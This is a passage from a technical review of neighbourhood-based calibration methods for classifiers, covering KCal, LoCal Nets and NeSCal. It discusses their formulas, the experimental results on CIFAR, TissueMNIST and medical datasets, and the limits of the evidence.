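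The seizure class illustrates the difference between the two forms of ECE. On IIIC, temperature scaling brought confidence in the predicted class close to accuracy, but the probabilities it gave to seizures remained far from their actual frequency, while KCal's were much closer. For a doctor weighing several possible diagnoses, this closer match matters more than a slightly lower ECE.

Comparisons with the uncalibrated network make every method look better than it is on CIFAR and SVHN, because Lin and colleagues trained those networks with label smoothing, which lowers the true class's target probability slightly below one. The CIFAR-10 network was right about 99 per cent of the time but had an ECE of 0.09 before calibration, and temperature scaling removed most of that error. Temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration are stronger baselines, and KCal's lead over them on photographs is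 usually modest.

KCal's results were least favourable on ImageNet, where accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points and NLL rose from 0.84 to 0.87, while the best of the other methods lowered NLL to 0.75. Class-wise ECE still improved, perhaps partly because Lin and colleagues excluded predicted probabilities below 0.01 when computing it. NLL includes these, and it heavily penalises a tiny probability for the correct class. A kernel estimate with 25 images per class can easily produce such a probability, because the input may have no close neighbour of the correct class, whereas the original final layer had learned from 1.28 million images.

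### Where the medical gains come from

The largest gains in accuracy are on medical data, where the calibration set resembled the test set more closely than the training set did. In IIIC, the class "other" made up 41 per cent of the training recordings but only 19 per cent of the calibration and test recordings. Medical experts labelled the calibration and test recordings, whereas the training set also contained labels that an algorithm had spread from one recording to others. Any method flexible enough to learn the new class proportions from the calibration set can gain accuracy, even without using the features.

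In the ordinary split, the calibration and test recordings came from the same patients. A test recording could have neighbours from the same patient, which a hospital would not have for a new patient. Lin and colleagues therefore ran a second version with 77 patients for calibration and 684 others for testing. KCal's gain in accuracy dropped from 7.8 to 3.0 percentage points on IIIC, and from 2.8 to 1.0 on ISRUC. Part of the drop may be because the calibration data in this version also covered fewer patients, and so less of the variation between them.

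Two further comparisons help separate the effect of the features from that of the calibration labels. Dirichlet calibration uses the same calibration labels but takes only the classifier's outputs as input. Lin and colleagues also ran KCal with logits as its input. The table shows the change in accuracy from the uncalibrated network, in percentage points.

| Data | Dirichlet calibration | KCal on logits | KCal on features |
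|---|---|---|---|
| IIIC | +5.3 | +6.7 | +7.8 |
| IIIC, separate patients | +4.5 | +2.5 | +3.0 |
| ISRUC | +1.4 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| ISRUC, separate patients | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| PN2017 | +5.3 | +5.3 | +5.7 |

On IIIC, KCal achieved 6.7 points of its 7.8-point gain without the features. With separate patients, Dirichlet calibration had a higher average accuracy than KCal, but results varied by about two points between repetitions, so it is uncertain which method is more accurate. Most of the gain on IIIC and PN2017 seems to come from fitting on labelled data like the test data, with the features adding about a point or less. On ISRUC, the gain is smaller, but the features account for a larger share of it.

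Separating the patients does not remove the whole advantage either, because the calibration patients still have expert labels and roughly the same mix of classes as the test patients. Lin and colleagues acknowledge the effect and suggest that the features transfer well to new patients but the best rule for turning them into a prediction varies between patients. They recommend that hospitals calibrate a model on their own data before using it. That is sound advice, but a hospital that expects new patients should judge KCal by the results with separate patients.

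Using features instead of logits matters more on CIFAR-100, where the training and calibration images come from the same pool. KCal maintained or slightly raised the accuracy of both networks when it used features, but lowered it by 1.0 point for one network and 2.5 points for the other when it used logits. With a hundred classes, distances between logits are evidently a poor guide to which images belong to the same class.

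### The costs of keeping the neighbours

KCal has to store the projected features and labels of the whole calibration set. For CIFAR-100 this means 5,000 vectors of 32 numbers, or 160,000 numbers, about 0.2 per cent of the size of the network. For ImageNet it means 3.2 million numbers. Each prediction also requires computing the distance to every stored example, so the work grows with the size of the calibration set and the number of dimensions. In the experiments this took negligible time compared with running the backbone. Training the projection took longer, about one hour for SVHN, compared with three for the network itself.

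In return, a user can inspect the examples behind a prediction and add new calibration examples without retraining anything. Only the bandwidth has to change as the set grows. Lin and colleagues found that the formula from their theory usually predicted the best bandwidth well, so a user would need to repeat the search only occasionally. On IIIC, however, the best bandwidth stopped shrinking beyond a certain number of examples. One explanation they offer is that the backbone had mapped recordings of different classes to the same features, so a smaller bandwidth could not help separate them.

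A shortage of labelled examples from rare classes limits KCal more than storage does. The PN2017 calibration set had 253 recordings, of which only about seven would belong to the rarest class. For most inputs, the estimated probability of that class then depends on one or two nearby stored examples, if there are any. Adding recordings of common classes does little to improve this estimate.

The kernel can also make KCal overconfident far from the data. If an input lies at distances 1 and 2 from two calibration examples of different classes, with a bandwidth of one and no other examples nearby, KCal gives the nearer example's class a probability of 0.82. At distances 10 and 11, the probability rises to 0.99997, although both examples are much less informative. The formula depends only on relative weights, so it does not account for every neighbour being far away.

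Users of PyHealth, an open-source library for machine learning on health data, may also run a simpler version of KCal than the published one. Unless they supply the training set, the library skips the projection and predicts from neighbours using distances between the backbone's original features. When it does train a projection, it lets recordings from the same patient serve as neighbours unless the user turns on a separate option.

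### What later methods kept and changed

*A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification* (Wang and Sabuncu, 2022), which appeared at about the same time as KCal, also replaces the final layer with a weighted average of labels, but its average has no learned parameters. On a range of image tasks, this head was better calibrated than an ordinary final layer at comparable accuracy, particularly when data were limited. This suggests that some of KCal's benefit comes from predicting with neighbours, not from its projection.

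Like KCal, *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) uses a kernel estimate in a learned representation, but it averages the gap between correctness and confidence instead of class labels, to find where an existing classifier is overconfident or underconfident. A simulation compared the kernel estimate with a network trained to predict the gap directly from each input. The network did well when the gap varied slowly across the input space, but quickly got worse as the gap varied faster. A single label is a very noisy target, and averaging over neighbours removes much of the noise.

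Other successors avoid the stored neighbours. Horowitz and Gal's training penalty uses no labels and adds no computation at prediction time. Barbera and colleagues keep KCal's learned features and its NLL on the kernel estimate, but train a new set of logits to match that estimate. The trained network can then predict without using any neighbours.

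## LoCal Nets: matching predictions to local class frequencies

LoCal Nets, which Barbera and colleagues presented at the AISTATS conference in May 2026, need neighbours only during training, whereas KCal has to store them because it uses them to make predictions. A LoCal Net is a small network that takes the features of a frozen backbone as input. It outputs new features, which determine which examples count as neighbours, and new logits. Training pushes the probabilities from these logits towards the class frequencies among the neighbours.

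### The network

On CIFAR-10, the backbone turns each image into 2,048 features h, and its original final layer turns these into ten logits z. The LoCal Net passes h through a single hidden layer of 64 units. Two separate output layers then read the hidden units. One produces 50 numbers, ũ, and the other produces ten, z̃. The new features u and the new logits z′ combine these with what the classifier already had:

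u = ũ + a · PCA(h) + b

z′ = z̃ + c · z + e

Here PCA(h) is the backbone's feature vector reduced to 50 entries by principal component analysis, and a, b, c and e are single learned numbers. Training starts with a and c at one and b and e close to zero, so the old features and logits are present from the start and the hidden layer only has to learn corrections to them. Barbera and colleagues say these residual links make training more stable.

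The offsets b and e have no effect, because adding e to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and adding b to every feature leaves all distances unchanged. If z̃ were zero, the new logits would be cz, so the factor c would act as temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/c. A LoCal Net can therefore reproduce temperature scaling and add a correction that depends on the features, so two images with the same old logits can receive different probabilities.

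A LoCal Net computes the new logits and the 50 new features separately from the same hidden layer. The features affect the predictions only through training, by determining the neighbours whose labels serve as targets and by helping to shape the hidden layer. In KCal, by contrast, the projected features determine every prediction. After training, a LoCal Net user can discard the 50-dimensional output, the kernel and the calibration examples, leaving one small layer on top of the backbone that adds negligible computation.

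The network is small compared with its backbone but large for a calibration method. On CIFAR-10 it has about 135,000 parameters, while Dirichlet calibration has 110 and temperature scaling has one. For CIFAR-100 the hidden layer has 128 units, which gives about 280,000 parameters in total. For TissueMNIST, a set of microscope images of kidney cells in eight classes, it has 256 units, which gives about 540,000.

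### The loss

Each training step uses a batch of 1,024 calibration examples. For every example i, the kernel estimate θᵢ gives the class frequencies among the other examples in the batch, weighted by their distance in the new features. The loss has two terms:

loss = (1/n) Σᵢ [ JS(pᵢ, θᵢ) + λ · NLL(θᵢ, yᵢ) ]

The alignment term, JS(pᵢ, θᵢ), is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the prediction and the kernel estimate. The NLL term scores the kernel estimate against the true label. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Barbera and colleagues kept it at one throughout.

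The Jensen-Shannon distance compares both distributions with their midpoint m = (p + θ)/2:

JS(p, θ) = √( ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(θ‖m) ), where KL(p‖m) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/mₖ)

The Jensen-Shannon distance is zero if the two distributions are equal and reaches its maximum, √(log 2) or about 0.83, if they share no class. In the earlier worked example, with a prediction of 0.7 and a kernel estimate of 0.81, it is 0.09. The distance compares each distribution with the midpoint of the two because the plain Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p‖θ) would be infinite whenever an example had no neighbours of a class to which the classifier gave some probability.

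If 80% of the kernel weight around a picture of a dog belongs to dogs and 20% to cats, the target for the logits is 0.8 and 0.2, instead of the 1 and 0 used in ordinary training. The loss never compares the new probabilities directly with the labels. Using these softer targets should make the predictions less overconfident.

### Why the loss needs both terms

The alignment term alone allows the useless solution described earlier. If the network gives every image the same features, every kernel estimate equals the base rates, and logits that are the same for every image can match them.

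The NLL term prevents this, because the base rates score poorly against the true labels. Gradient descent can lower this term only by moving images closer to others of their class and farther from the rest. The same term is KCal's training objective, but LoCal Nets learn from random batches of the calibration set.

However, the NLL term also has an extreme solution, in which the network moves all calibration examples of a class to one point, far from the points of the other classes. Every kernel estimate then gives the true class a probability of one, the logits can match it, and the total loss is zero. The classifier would be completely certain about every calibration example, and probably overconfident about new ones. Barbera and colleagues mention the risk that classes collapse and introduce λ as a safeguard, but they report no experiments with other values of λ. In practice, the narrow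 hidden layer, dropout (which switches off a random 30 to 50 per cent of the hidden units at each step) and short training probably provide the protection. On CIFAR-10, 22 passes over 9,000 examples amount to only about 200 steps.

Reusing one dataset makes this risk more serious, because learned features separate the classes more cleanly on the data used to learn them. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, the distance between the two class averages was about 2.5 in the raw inputs of both the training and the calibration data, but in the learned features it was 3.66 for the training data and 2.98 for the calibration data. KCal avoids the problem by taking its neighbours from data not used to train its projection. LoCal Nets use the same calibration examples to learn their features and to compute the target frequencies from the labels, and hold back only a tenth of the calibration set to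 check the result.

### Why a small bandwidth makes training collapse

The bandwidth of 10 was about the smallest at which the NLL term converged reliably on CIFAR-10. Smaller values led to what Barbera and colleagues call "training collapse". They don't analyse the cause, but a simple example suggests one. Suppose an image has two neighbours, one of the wrong class at a squared distance of 1 and one of the right class at a squared distance of 2. With the kernel exp(−d²/γ), the NLL term depends on the bandwidth γ as follows.

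| Bandwidth | Estimated probability of the true class | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 10.0 |

At a bandwidth of 0.1, a few images whose nearest neighbour is from another class dominate the batch. The next batch contains different neighbours, so it pulls the features in other directions. Same-class examples farther away have almost no weight, so they do little to steady the updates.

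The alignment term can also reward false certainty when each estimate depends on very few labels. If inputs are positive 30 per cent of the time and each has effectively one neighbour, the target is 1 in 30 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest. Predicting 0.3, the correct value, then gives an average Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.42, while predicting 0 gives only 0.25. NLL is a proper score, so it is lowest on average at 0.3. With a hundred effective neighbours, the targets cluster around 0.3 and the problem nearly disappears, except for classes so rare that most neighbourhoods contain none of their examples.

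If the bandwidth is too wide, all examples in the batch count almost equally, so the kernel estimates stay near the base rates and do little to shape the features.

The network can change the scale of its own features during training, so a bandwidth of 10 determines how local the method is at the start of training but not at the end.

### What the consistency theorem guarantees

The alignment term is the average distance between predictions and kernel estimates. Barbera and colleagues prove that if the kernel estimates converge to the true class probabilities as data accumulate, this term converges to the average distance between predictions and true probabilities.

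The proof explains why they use the distance and not its square, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The distance obeys the triangle inequality, so replacing the true probabilities q with the estimate θ can change it by at most JS(q, θ). A standard inequality then bounds this error:

JS(q, θ) ≤ √( (log 2 / 2) · ‖q − θ‖₁ )

As the estimate becomes exact, the right-hand side goes to zero, but slowly. When the class probabilities are off by a total of 0.1, the bound is 0.19, and cutting the error to 0.01 reduces the bound only to 0.06.

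The theorem assumes that the bandwidth shrinks as the amount of data grows without limit, but training uses a fixed bandwidth and 1,024 examples in 50 dimensions, or about ten per class on CIFAR-100. Barbera and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only in the limit and that the kernel estimates can be noticeably biased with limited data. As with KCal, the estimates converge to the class frequencies given the learned features, so the theorem can't show that these features preserve the information needed to tell images apart.

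With limited data, the kernel estimate can also be a worse target than the prediction it replaces, as Wang and colleagues found away from the class boundary. Their own method, LAPE, therefore leaves the features alone and mixes two predictions:

p = (1 − α) · p_global + α · p_local

where p_global comes from an ordinary calibrator such as temperature scaling and p_local from the neighbours' labels. LAPE chooses α separately for each input, according to how well the mixture would have predicted the labels of nearby calibration examples, and α can be zero. LoCal Nets start from the old logits, but their loss contains nothing that rewards staying close to them where the neighbours are uninformative.

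### The experiments

Barbera and colleagues tested LoCal Nets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TissueMNIST. They used ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and TissueMNIST and a ResNet-152 for CIFAR-100. For the two CIFAR sets, they fine-tuned the last block and a new final layer for nine passes over the data.

They split the data in an unusual way to get large test sets. They divided the 50,000 official training images in each CIFAR set into 22,500 for training, 5,000 for validation and 22,500 for testing. The 10,000 official test images became the calibration set, with 9,000 for fitting the calibrators and 1,000 for validation. For TissueMNIST, the training and test sets had about 82,500 images each and the calibration set had about 40,000. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

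The table gives the averages. "KCal + JS" is KCal trained with the Jensen-Shannon term. ECE here is class-wise, weighted by how common each class is.

| Data | Method | LCE | MLCE | ECE | Accuracy (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Uncalibrated | 0.0154 | 0.874 | 0.0153 | 88.4 | 0.494 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.0127 | 0.820 | 0.0072 | 88.4 | 0.362 |
| | Dirichlet | 0.0099 | 0.813 | 0.0037 | 89.0 | 0.332 |
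| | KCal | 0.0095 | 0.792 | 0.0054 | 89.3 | 0.340 |
| | KCal + JS | 0.0086 | 0.819 | 0.0045 | 89.3 | 0.340 |
| | LoCal Nets | 0.0079 | 0.628 | 0.0048 | 88.8 | 0.347 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uncalibrated | 0.0032 | 0.825 | 0.0039 | 67.0 | 1.502 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.0034 | 0.824 | 0.0024 | 67.0 | 1.277 |
| | Dirichlet | 0.0027 | 0.812 | 0.0019 | 69.0 | 1.154 |
| | KCal | 0.0043 | 0.759 | 0.0044 | 67.9 | 1.351 |
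| | KCal + JS | 0.0043 | 0.758 | 0.0044 | 67.9 | 1.352 |
| | LoCal Nets | 0.0024 | 0.702 | 0.0018 | 68.8 | 1.125 |
| TissueMNIST | Uncalibrated | 0.0768 | 0.970 | 0.0725 | 60.3 | 2.100 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.0413 | 0.962 | 0.0196 | 60.3 | 1.112 |
| | Dirichlet | 0.0276 | 0.964 | 0.0062 | 61.7 | 1.052 |
| | KCal | 0.0165 | 0.718 | 0.0126 | 63.2 | 1.021 |
| | KCal + JS | 0.0177 | 0.691 | 0.0144 | 63.2 | 1.027 |
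| | LoCal Nets | 0.0144 | 0.729 | 0.0100 | 63.0 | 1.012 |

These figures come from the full results table in the paper's appendix, which differs from the main text in several places. Dirichlet calibration's NLL on CIFAR-100 is 1.265 in the text but 1.154 in the table. The text also states that only LoCal Nets improve accuracy, although in the table Dirichlet calibration improves it on all three datasets. A figure caption gives the reductions on CIFAR-10 as 64 per cent for MLCE and 36 per cent for LCE, but in the table they are 28 and 49 per cent.

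LoCal Nets have the lowest LCE on every dataset. Compared with Dirichlet calibration, they reduce it by 20 per cent on CIFAR-10, 11 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 48 per cent on TissueMNIST. But Dirichlet calibration has a clearly better ECE than LoCal Nets on CIFAR-10 and TissueMNIST, and the difference on CIFAR-100 is no larger than the variation between seeds. Dirichlet calibration also has the best NLL on CIFAR-10, while LoCal Nets have the best on the other two datasets.

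The NLL differences are modest. On CIFAR-100, the geometric mean probability given to the true class across test images is 32.5 per cent for LoCal Nets and 31.5 per cent for Dirichlet calibration. On TissueMNIST, the figures are 36.3 and 34.9 per cent. Most of the improvement over the uncalibrated classifier does not require features. The uncalibrated TissueMNIST model was so overconfident that its NLL was no better than 2.08, the result of giving all eight classes equal probability. Temperature scaling alone reduced its NLL to 1.11.

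### How far to trust the local scores

The LCE comparison favours LoCal Nets in at least one respect, because Barbera and colleagues computed the score with the same bandwidth of 10 that they used to train the method. A LoCal Net learns to match frequencies over neighbourhoods of roughly that width, whereas temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration are fitted without a kernel. The results cover only this bandwidth, so they don't show whether the advantage holds at others.

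The choice of feature space could matter more. The paper's description of the metric gives the bins and the bandwidth, but not which features were used to compute distances for each method. If all methods were scored in the backbone's features, the comparison is fair. If they were all scored in the LoCal Net's new features, the comparison favours the LoCal Net, because its logits were trained to match neighbours in that space. If each method was scored in its own features, differences in LCE may partly reflect differences in feature scale.

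MLCE is even weaker evidence. On CIFAR-100, Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores of each class, came closest to LoCal Nets, with an MLCE of 0.703 against 0.702. But its LCE of 0.0053 and NLL of 1.618 were both worse than with no calibration, so a good MLCE is little evidence that a method's probabilities are good. A feature space with fewer isolated points could also lower MLCE without any change in the predictions.

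### Reshaped features or extra labels?

The uncalibrated CIFAR classifiers were trained on 22,500 labels, and LoCal Nets add another 9,000, or 40 per cent more. On CIFAR-100, that is 90 images per class on top of 225. A network with hundreds of thousands of parameters could become a better classifier by training on these extra labels, whatever loss function it used.

The extra labels are enough to explain the gains in accuracy on the CIFAR sets, because Dirichlet calibration, which doesn't use the features, became slightly more accurate than LoCal Nets on both with the same labels. The evidence that features help is better on TissueMNIST, where Dirichlet calibration gained 1.4 percentage points, LoCal Nets 2.7 and KCal 2.9. The three methods that use features all ended within 0.2 points of one another, so the advantage seems to come from access to the features and not from anything particular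 to LoCal Nets.

A calibrator can use features without reshaping them according to neighbourhoods. The comparison lacks a control that does this, namely a network with the same hidden layer and residual links as LoCal Nets, trained on the same calibration labels with ordinary NLL on its logits and no kernel. If that network matched LoCal Nets, the added capacity would explain the results. Without it, the comparison can't separate the effect of reshaping from that of fitting a larger model to more data.

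Comparing the two versions of KCal gives a limited test of the Jensen-Shannon term. Adding it lowered LCE from 0.0095 to 0.0086 on CIFAR-10, changed nothing on CIFAR-100 and raised LCE from 0.0165 to 0.0177 on TissueMNIST. ECE moved in the same directions, so the term did not consistently help KCal. This suggests that the distance itself is not what improves calibration. It does not show that LoCal Nets could do without the term, because there it is the only thing that trains the new logits.

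LoCal Nets compare more favourably with KCal when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, both KCal versions had a higher LCE than the uncalibrated classifier and a worse NLL than temperature scaling. With about ninety calibration images per class, a kernel estimate often gives the true class very little probability, which also hurt KCal on ImageNet. LoCal Nets learn from similarly noisy estimates but keep a link to the original logits, which reflect what the original final layer learned from the training set. That link is a plausible reason for their NLL of 1.125 against KCal's 1.351, though this has again not been tested by removing the link.

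All of these classifiers also had far more room for improvement than the CIFAR networks on which Lin and colleagues tested KCal. A second network might gain less from the features of a better-trained backbone.

### A successor without a kernel

The same researchers have since achieved lower LCE without training against neighbours. In *Divide et Calibra*, Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026) argue that local methods lose information when they compress the features to a few dimensions (50 in LoCal Nets). Their new method keeps the full length of the feature vector but makes it coarser. It cuts the vector into 64 segments and replaces each with the nearest of 64 learned prototypes, called codewords. Each codeword has its own calibration parameters, and the correction for an input combines the parameters of its 64 codewords.

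This addresses the shortage of labels in sparse regions. A combination of codewords may occur only once, but each of its codewords also occurs in many other images, so the method can estimate its parameters from all of them. Training uses ordinary NLL on the final predictions.

The codeword method had an LCE of 0.0059 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0017 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.0079 and 0.0024 for LoCal Nets on the same splits. The improvement was largest for examples with few effective neighbours. So a calibrator can get a good local score without matching a kernel estimate during training, even when the score uses a kernel. On NLL, the codeword method was comparable to the strongest competing methods but not consistently better. Barbera and colleagues suggest that future calibrators should learn when to apply a local correction and when to rely on a global one.

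On TissueMNIST, the successor scored 0.0083 and LoCal Nets scored 0.0208. The original paper reported 0.0144 for LoCal Nets, and the gap between the two LoCal Nets results is several times larger than the variation between seeds in either study. The newer result is also higher than the 0.0165 that KCal achieved in the original experiments, so LoCal Nets' lead over KCal on TissueMNIST may depend on details of training or scoring.

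## Smoothing and matching predictions across neighbours while the classifier trains

KCal and LoCal Nets leave the backbone unchanged. Horowitz and Gal's NeSCal ("neighbourhood smoothing for calibration") penalises disagreement between neighbours during training, normally while the backbone is still learning.

### How NeSCal trains a classifier

Training begins as usual, by minimising cross-entropy, which is the average NLL on the training labels. After a warm-up period, NeSCal computes the features of every training example and links each example to the ten others whose feature vectors point in the most similar directions. The resulting graph stays fixed for the rest of training. From then on the loss is

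loss = NLL + λ · (average of JS(pᵢ, pⱼ) over all links from i to j)

The loss of LoCal Nets uses the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS. Horowitz and Gal compute the divergence with base-2 logarithms, so it ranges from zero to one. For two-class predictions of 0.9 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.047. The weight λ starts at a chosen value and falls smoothly to zero by the end of training.

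The warm-up is necessary because an untrained network's features are a poor guide to which examples belong together. Horowitz and Gal choose the warm-up length and the initial λ by validation NLL. For CIFAR networks, which train for 200 passes over the data, they try warm-ups of 50 to 125 passes.

Computing predictions for ten neighbours of every example would make training several times slower. NeSCal instead stores the latest prediction for each training example and uses the stored value whenever a neighbour is not in the current batch. It treats the neighbour's prediction as a constant, so each link pulls example i's prediction towards j's but not the reverse. The gradient passes through the final layer into the backbone. Once the graph is fixed, feature distances do not appear in the loss, so the loss changes the features only through the predictions. In KCal and LoCal Nets, by contrast,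 training acts on the distances directly.

The penalty uses no labels, so it does not measure whether predictions match class frequencies. It is zero whenever linked examples receive the same prediction, even a wrong one. As in LoCal Nets, the NLL term prevents the network from making the same prediction for every input. The NLL also indirectly connects the penalty to local class frequencies, because if a group of examples had to share one prediction, their NLL would be lowest when that prediction equalled the group's class frequencies. This works only if the loss is a proper score, meaning that predicting the true class probabilities minimises its expected value. Label smoothing and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, do not meet this condition, so Horowitz and Gal avoid combining the penalty with either.

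### Which errors averaging can remove

Let c be the classifier's confidence on an example and a the true probability that its predicted class is correct. If example i is well calibrated, the error at its neighbour j is limited by

|cⱼ − aⱼ| ≤ |cᵢ − aᵢ| + |cᵢ − cⱼ| + |aᵢ − aⱼ|

This follows from applying the triangle inequality to the path from cⱼ through cᵢ and aᵢ to aⱼ. The three terms on the right are the error at i, the difference in confidence and the difference in true rates. NeSCal's penalty directly controls only the difference in confidence, which is at most √(2 ln 2 · JS(pᵢ, pⱼ)). For predictions of 0.9 and 0.7, this limit is 0.25 and the actual difference is 0.2. The limit is much looser in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the typical difference was 2 to 4 per cent of the limit, so the inequality can be used to identify which quantities matter but not to predict the size of the errors.

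Rearranging the same terms gives a lower limit on the errors:

|cᵢ − aᵢ| + |cⱼ − aⱼ| ≥ |aᵢ − aⱼ| − |cᵢ − cⱼ|

If two neighbours have true rates 0.2 apart and training makes their confidences equal, their errors must add up to at least 0.2.

To see when smoothing helps, suppose that both examples have the same predicted class and that their average replaces both confidences. Write e = c − a for the signed error, which is positive for overconfidence. The total squared error splits into two parts:

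eᵢ² + eⱼ² = ½(eᵢ + eⱼ)² + ½(eᵢ − eⱼ)²

The part with the plus sign measures the error that the neighbours share. Averaging leaves it unchanged, because the sum of the two confidences stays the same. The part with the minus sign measures how much their errors differ. Once the confidences are equal, the errors differ only because the true rates do, so this part becomes ½(aᵢ − aⱼ)². Averaging therefore reduces the squared error exactly when

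(aᵢ − aⱼ)² < (eᵢ − eⱼ)²

Horowitz and Gal prove this for the expected error over repeated training runs. For a single pair, averaging helps if the true rate of the higher-confidence example exceeds the other's by less than half the difference in confidence. The table applies this rule to three pairs, each with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7; averaging changes both to 0.8.

| True rates | Errors before | Errors after | Squared error before | Squared error after |
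|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | +0.1, −0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | +0.1, +0.1 | 0, +0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 and 0.65 | −0.05, +0.05 | −0.15, +0.15 | 0.005 | 0.045 |

Suppose a classifier assigns confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 to two neighbouring examples, and smoothing averages both to 0.8. If the true rates are both 0.8, averaging removes the error. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the classifier was overconfident by 0.1 on both examples. Averaging leaves the mean overconfidence at 0.1 but concentrates it on one example, which doubles the squared error. The right correction is to lower both confidences by 0.1, which a global adjustment such as temperature scaling can approximate. If the true rates are 0.95 and 0.65, the classifier was nearly right, and averaging erases a real difference between the examples.

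A penalty usually moves neighbours' predictions only part of the way towards each other, which is safer than averaging them fully. If two neighbours' confidences differed by 0.2 and their true rates by 0.15, full averaging would increase the error, but narrowing the confidence gap to 0.15 would reduce it.

Some of the differences between neighbours' errors are due to chance in training, such as the random initial weights. If neighbours have the same average error, averaging their predictions helps when their true rates differ by less than σ√(2(1 − ρ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors between training runs and ρ is the correlation between the neighbours' errors. For ResNet-50 networks trained with cross-entropy alone, Horowitz and Gal estimated this threshold at 0.055 on CIFAR-10 and 0.102 on CIFAR-100, so only neighbours with quite similar true rates would benefit. NeSCal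 reduced the estimates to 0.038 and 0.088, as expected if it removes some of the random variation.

They also tested the theory on artificial data with known probabilities. In one dataset, random labels in half of the classes made the network overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others. NeSCal's confidences were closer to the true rates than those from the best single temperature, even though the temperature was chosen using the test data. In the other dataset, some classes lay closer together and the errors had the same sign everywhere. The single temperature worked best there, and NeSCal did worse than ordinary training.

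### Penalising the shared error

An earlier training penalty targets the error that averaging doesn't remove. *Calibration by Distribution Matching* (Marx, Zalouk and Ermon, 2023) builds on the observation that if a classifier is calibrated, labels drawn at random from its predictions should have the same distribution as the real labels. Comparing the two distributions across inputs with the same predicted probability vector gives strong calibration, while comparing them across inputs with similar features gives local calibration.

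They measure the difference between real and drawn labels with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel-based distance between two distributions, and add it to the training loss:

loss = NLL + λ · MMD²

For local calibration, one can use a kernel κ on the features together with a label kernel that is one for equal labels and zero otherwise. The squared discrepancy then becomes an average over pairs of examples of

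κ(hᵢ, hⱼ) · (yᵢ − pᵢ)·(yⱼ − pⱼ)

where the second dot is the inner product of the two error vectors. The penalty is large when nearby examples have errors in the same direction, as in the pair with true rates of 0.8 and 0.6. If two neighbours are so close that the kernel barely distinguishes them, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 cancel and incur almost no penalty. NeSCal can remove those opposite errors but not the shared one, so the two penalties complement each other.

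The distribution-matching penalty depends on the training labels, so it vanishes when a network has memorised them. Every yᵢ − pᵢ is then zero, however overconfident the network is on new inputs. Marx and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty does not guarantee calibration on new data, and they recommend post-hoc calibration as well. NeSCal's penalty remains positive in this case wherever linked examples have different labels.

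Local matching also needs enough close pairs in each batch. Marx and colleagues found batches of 64 examples sufficient in practice, but with a hundred equally common classes, most would appear no more than once in such a batch. NeSCal avoids this problem by finding neighbours in the whole training set.

On five classification and five regression tasks, all using tabular data, Marx and colleagues found that training with their penalties improved calibration and decision quality compared with post-hoc recalibration alone. It also made the forecasts sharper, meaning more informative. Horowitz and Gal did not test distribution matching, but they did test MMCE, a kernel penalty from *Trainable Calibration Measures for Neural Networks from Kernel Mean Embeddings* (Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain, 2018). Marx and colleagues describe MMCE as a special case of their method that covers only the confidence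 in the predicted class.

### Results without recalibration

Horowitz and Gal compared NeSCal with plain cross-entropy and six other training methods: MMCE, focal loss, label smoothing, margin-based label smoothing, and two further calibration penalties. They chose every method's settings by validation NLL and usually averaged the results over four training runs.

The eleven test settings cover images, tabular data and text. The image networks are ResNet-50 and WideResNet (WRN). Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of photographs. Helena, Jannis and Covertype are tabular datasets with 100, 4 and 7 classes, respectively. The text tasks are sorting newsgroup posts by topic and predicting the ratings of Amazon reviews. The table compares NeSCal with cross-entropy (CE), and its last column gives the lowest ECE among the eight methods. All figures are percentages.

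| Setting | Reduction in NLL | Accuracy, CE | Accuracy, NeSCal | ECE, CE | ECE, NeSCal | Lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 10.8 | 93.7 | 94.3 | 2.46 | 2.29 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN | 11.2 | 95.1 | 94.9 | 2.75 | 2.39 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 8.6 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 5.90 | 3.95 | 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN | 11.7 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 8.19 | 4.60 | 1.87 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3.9 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 5.75 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
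| Helena | 0.5 | 37.6 | 37.8 | 1.36 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Jannis | 0.8 | 70.5 | 70.9 | 1.51 | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Covertype | 0.7 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 0.48 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.3 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 5.72 | 4.80 | 2.11 |
| Amazon, five classes | 0.4 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 8.14 | 8.37 | 5.50 |
| Amazon, two classes | 0.6 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 3.07 | 3.75 | 0.92 |

NLL fell in all eleven settings, by 3.9 to 11.7 per cent on images and by 0.4 to 1.3 per cent on tables and text. Accuracy rose in nine of them. Many of the smaller differences, including the changes in NLL on Covertype and the two-class Amazon task, are within the variation between runs, but the gains on CIFAR-100 are too large to be explained that way.

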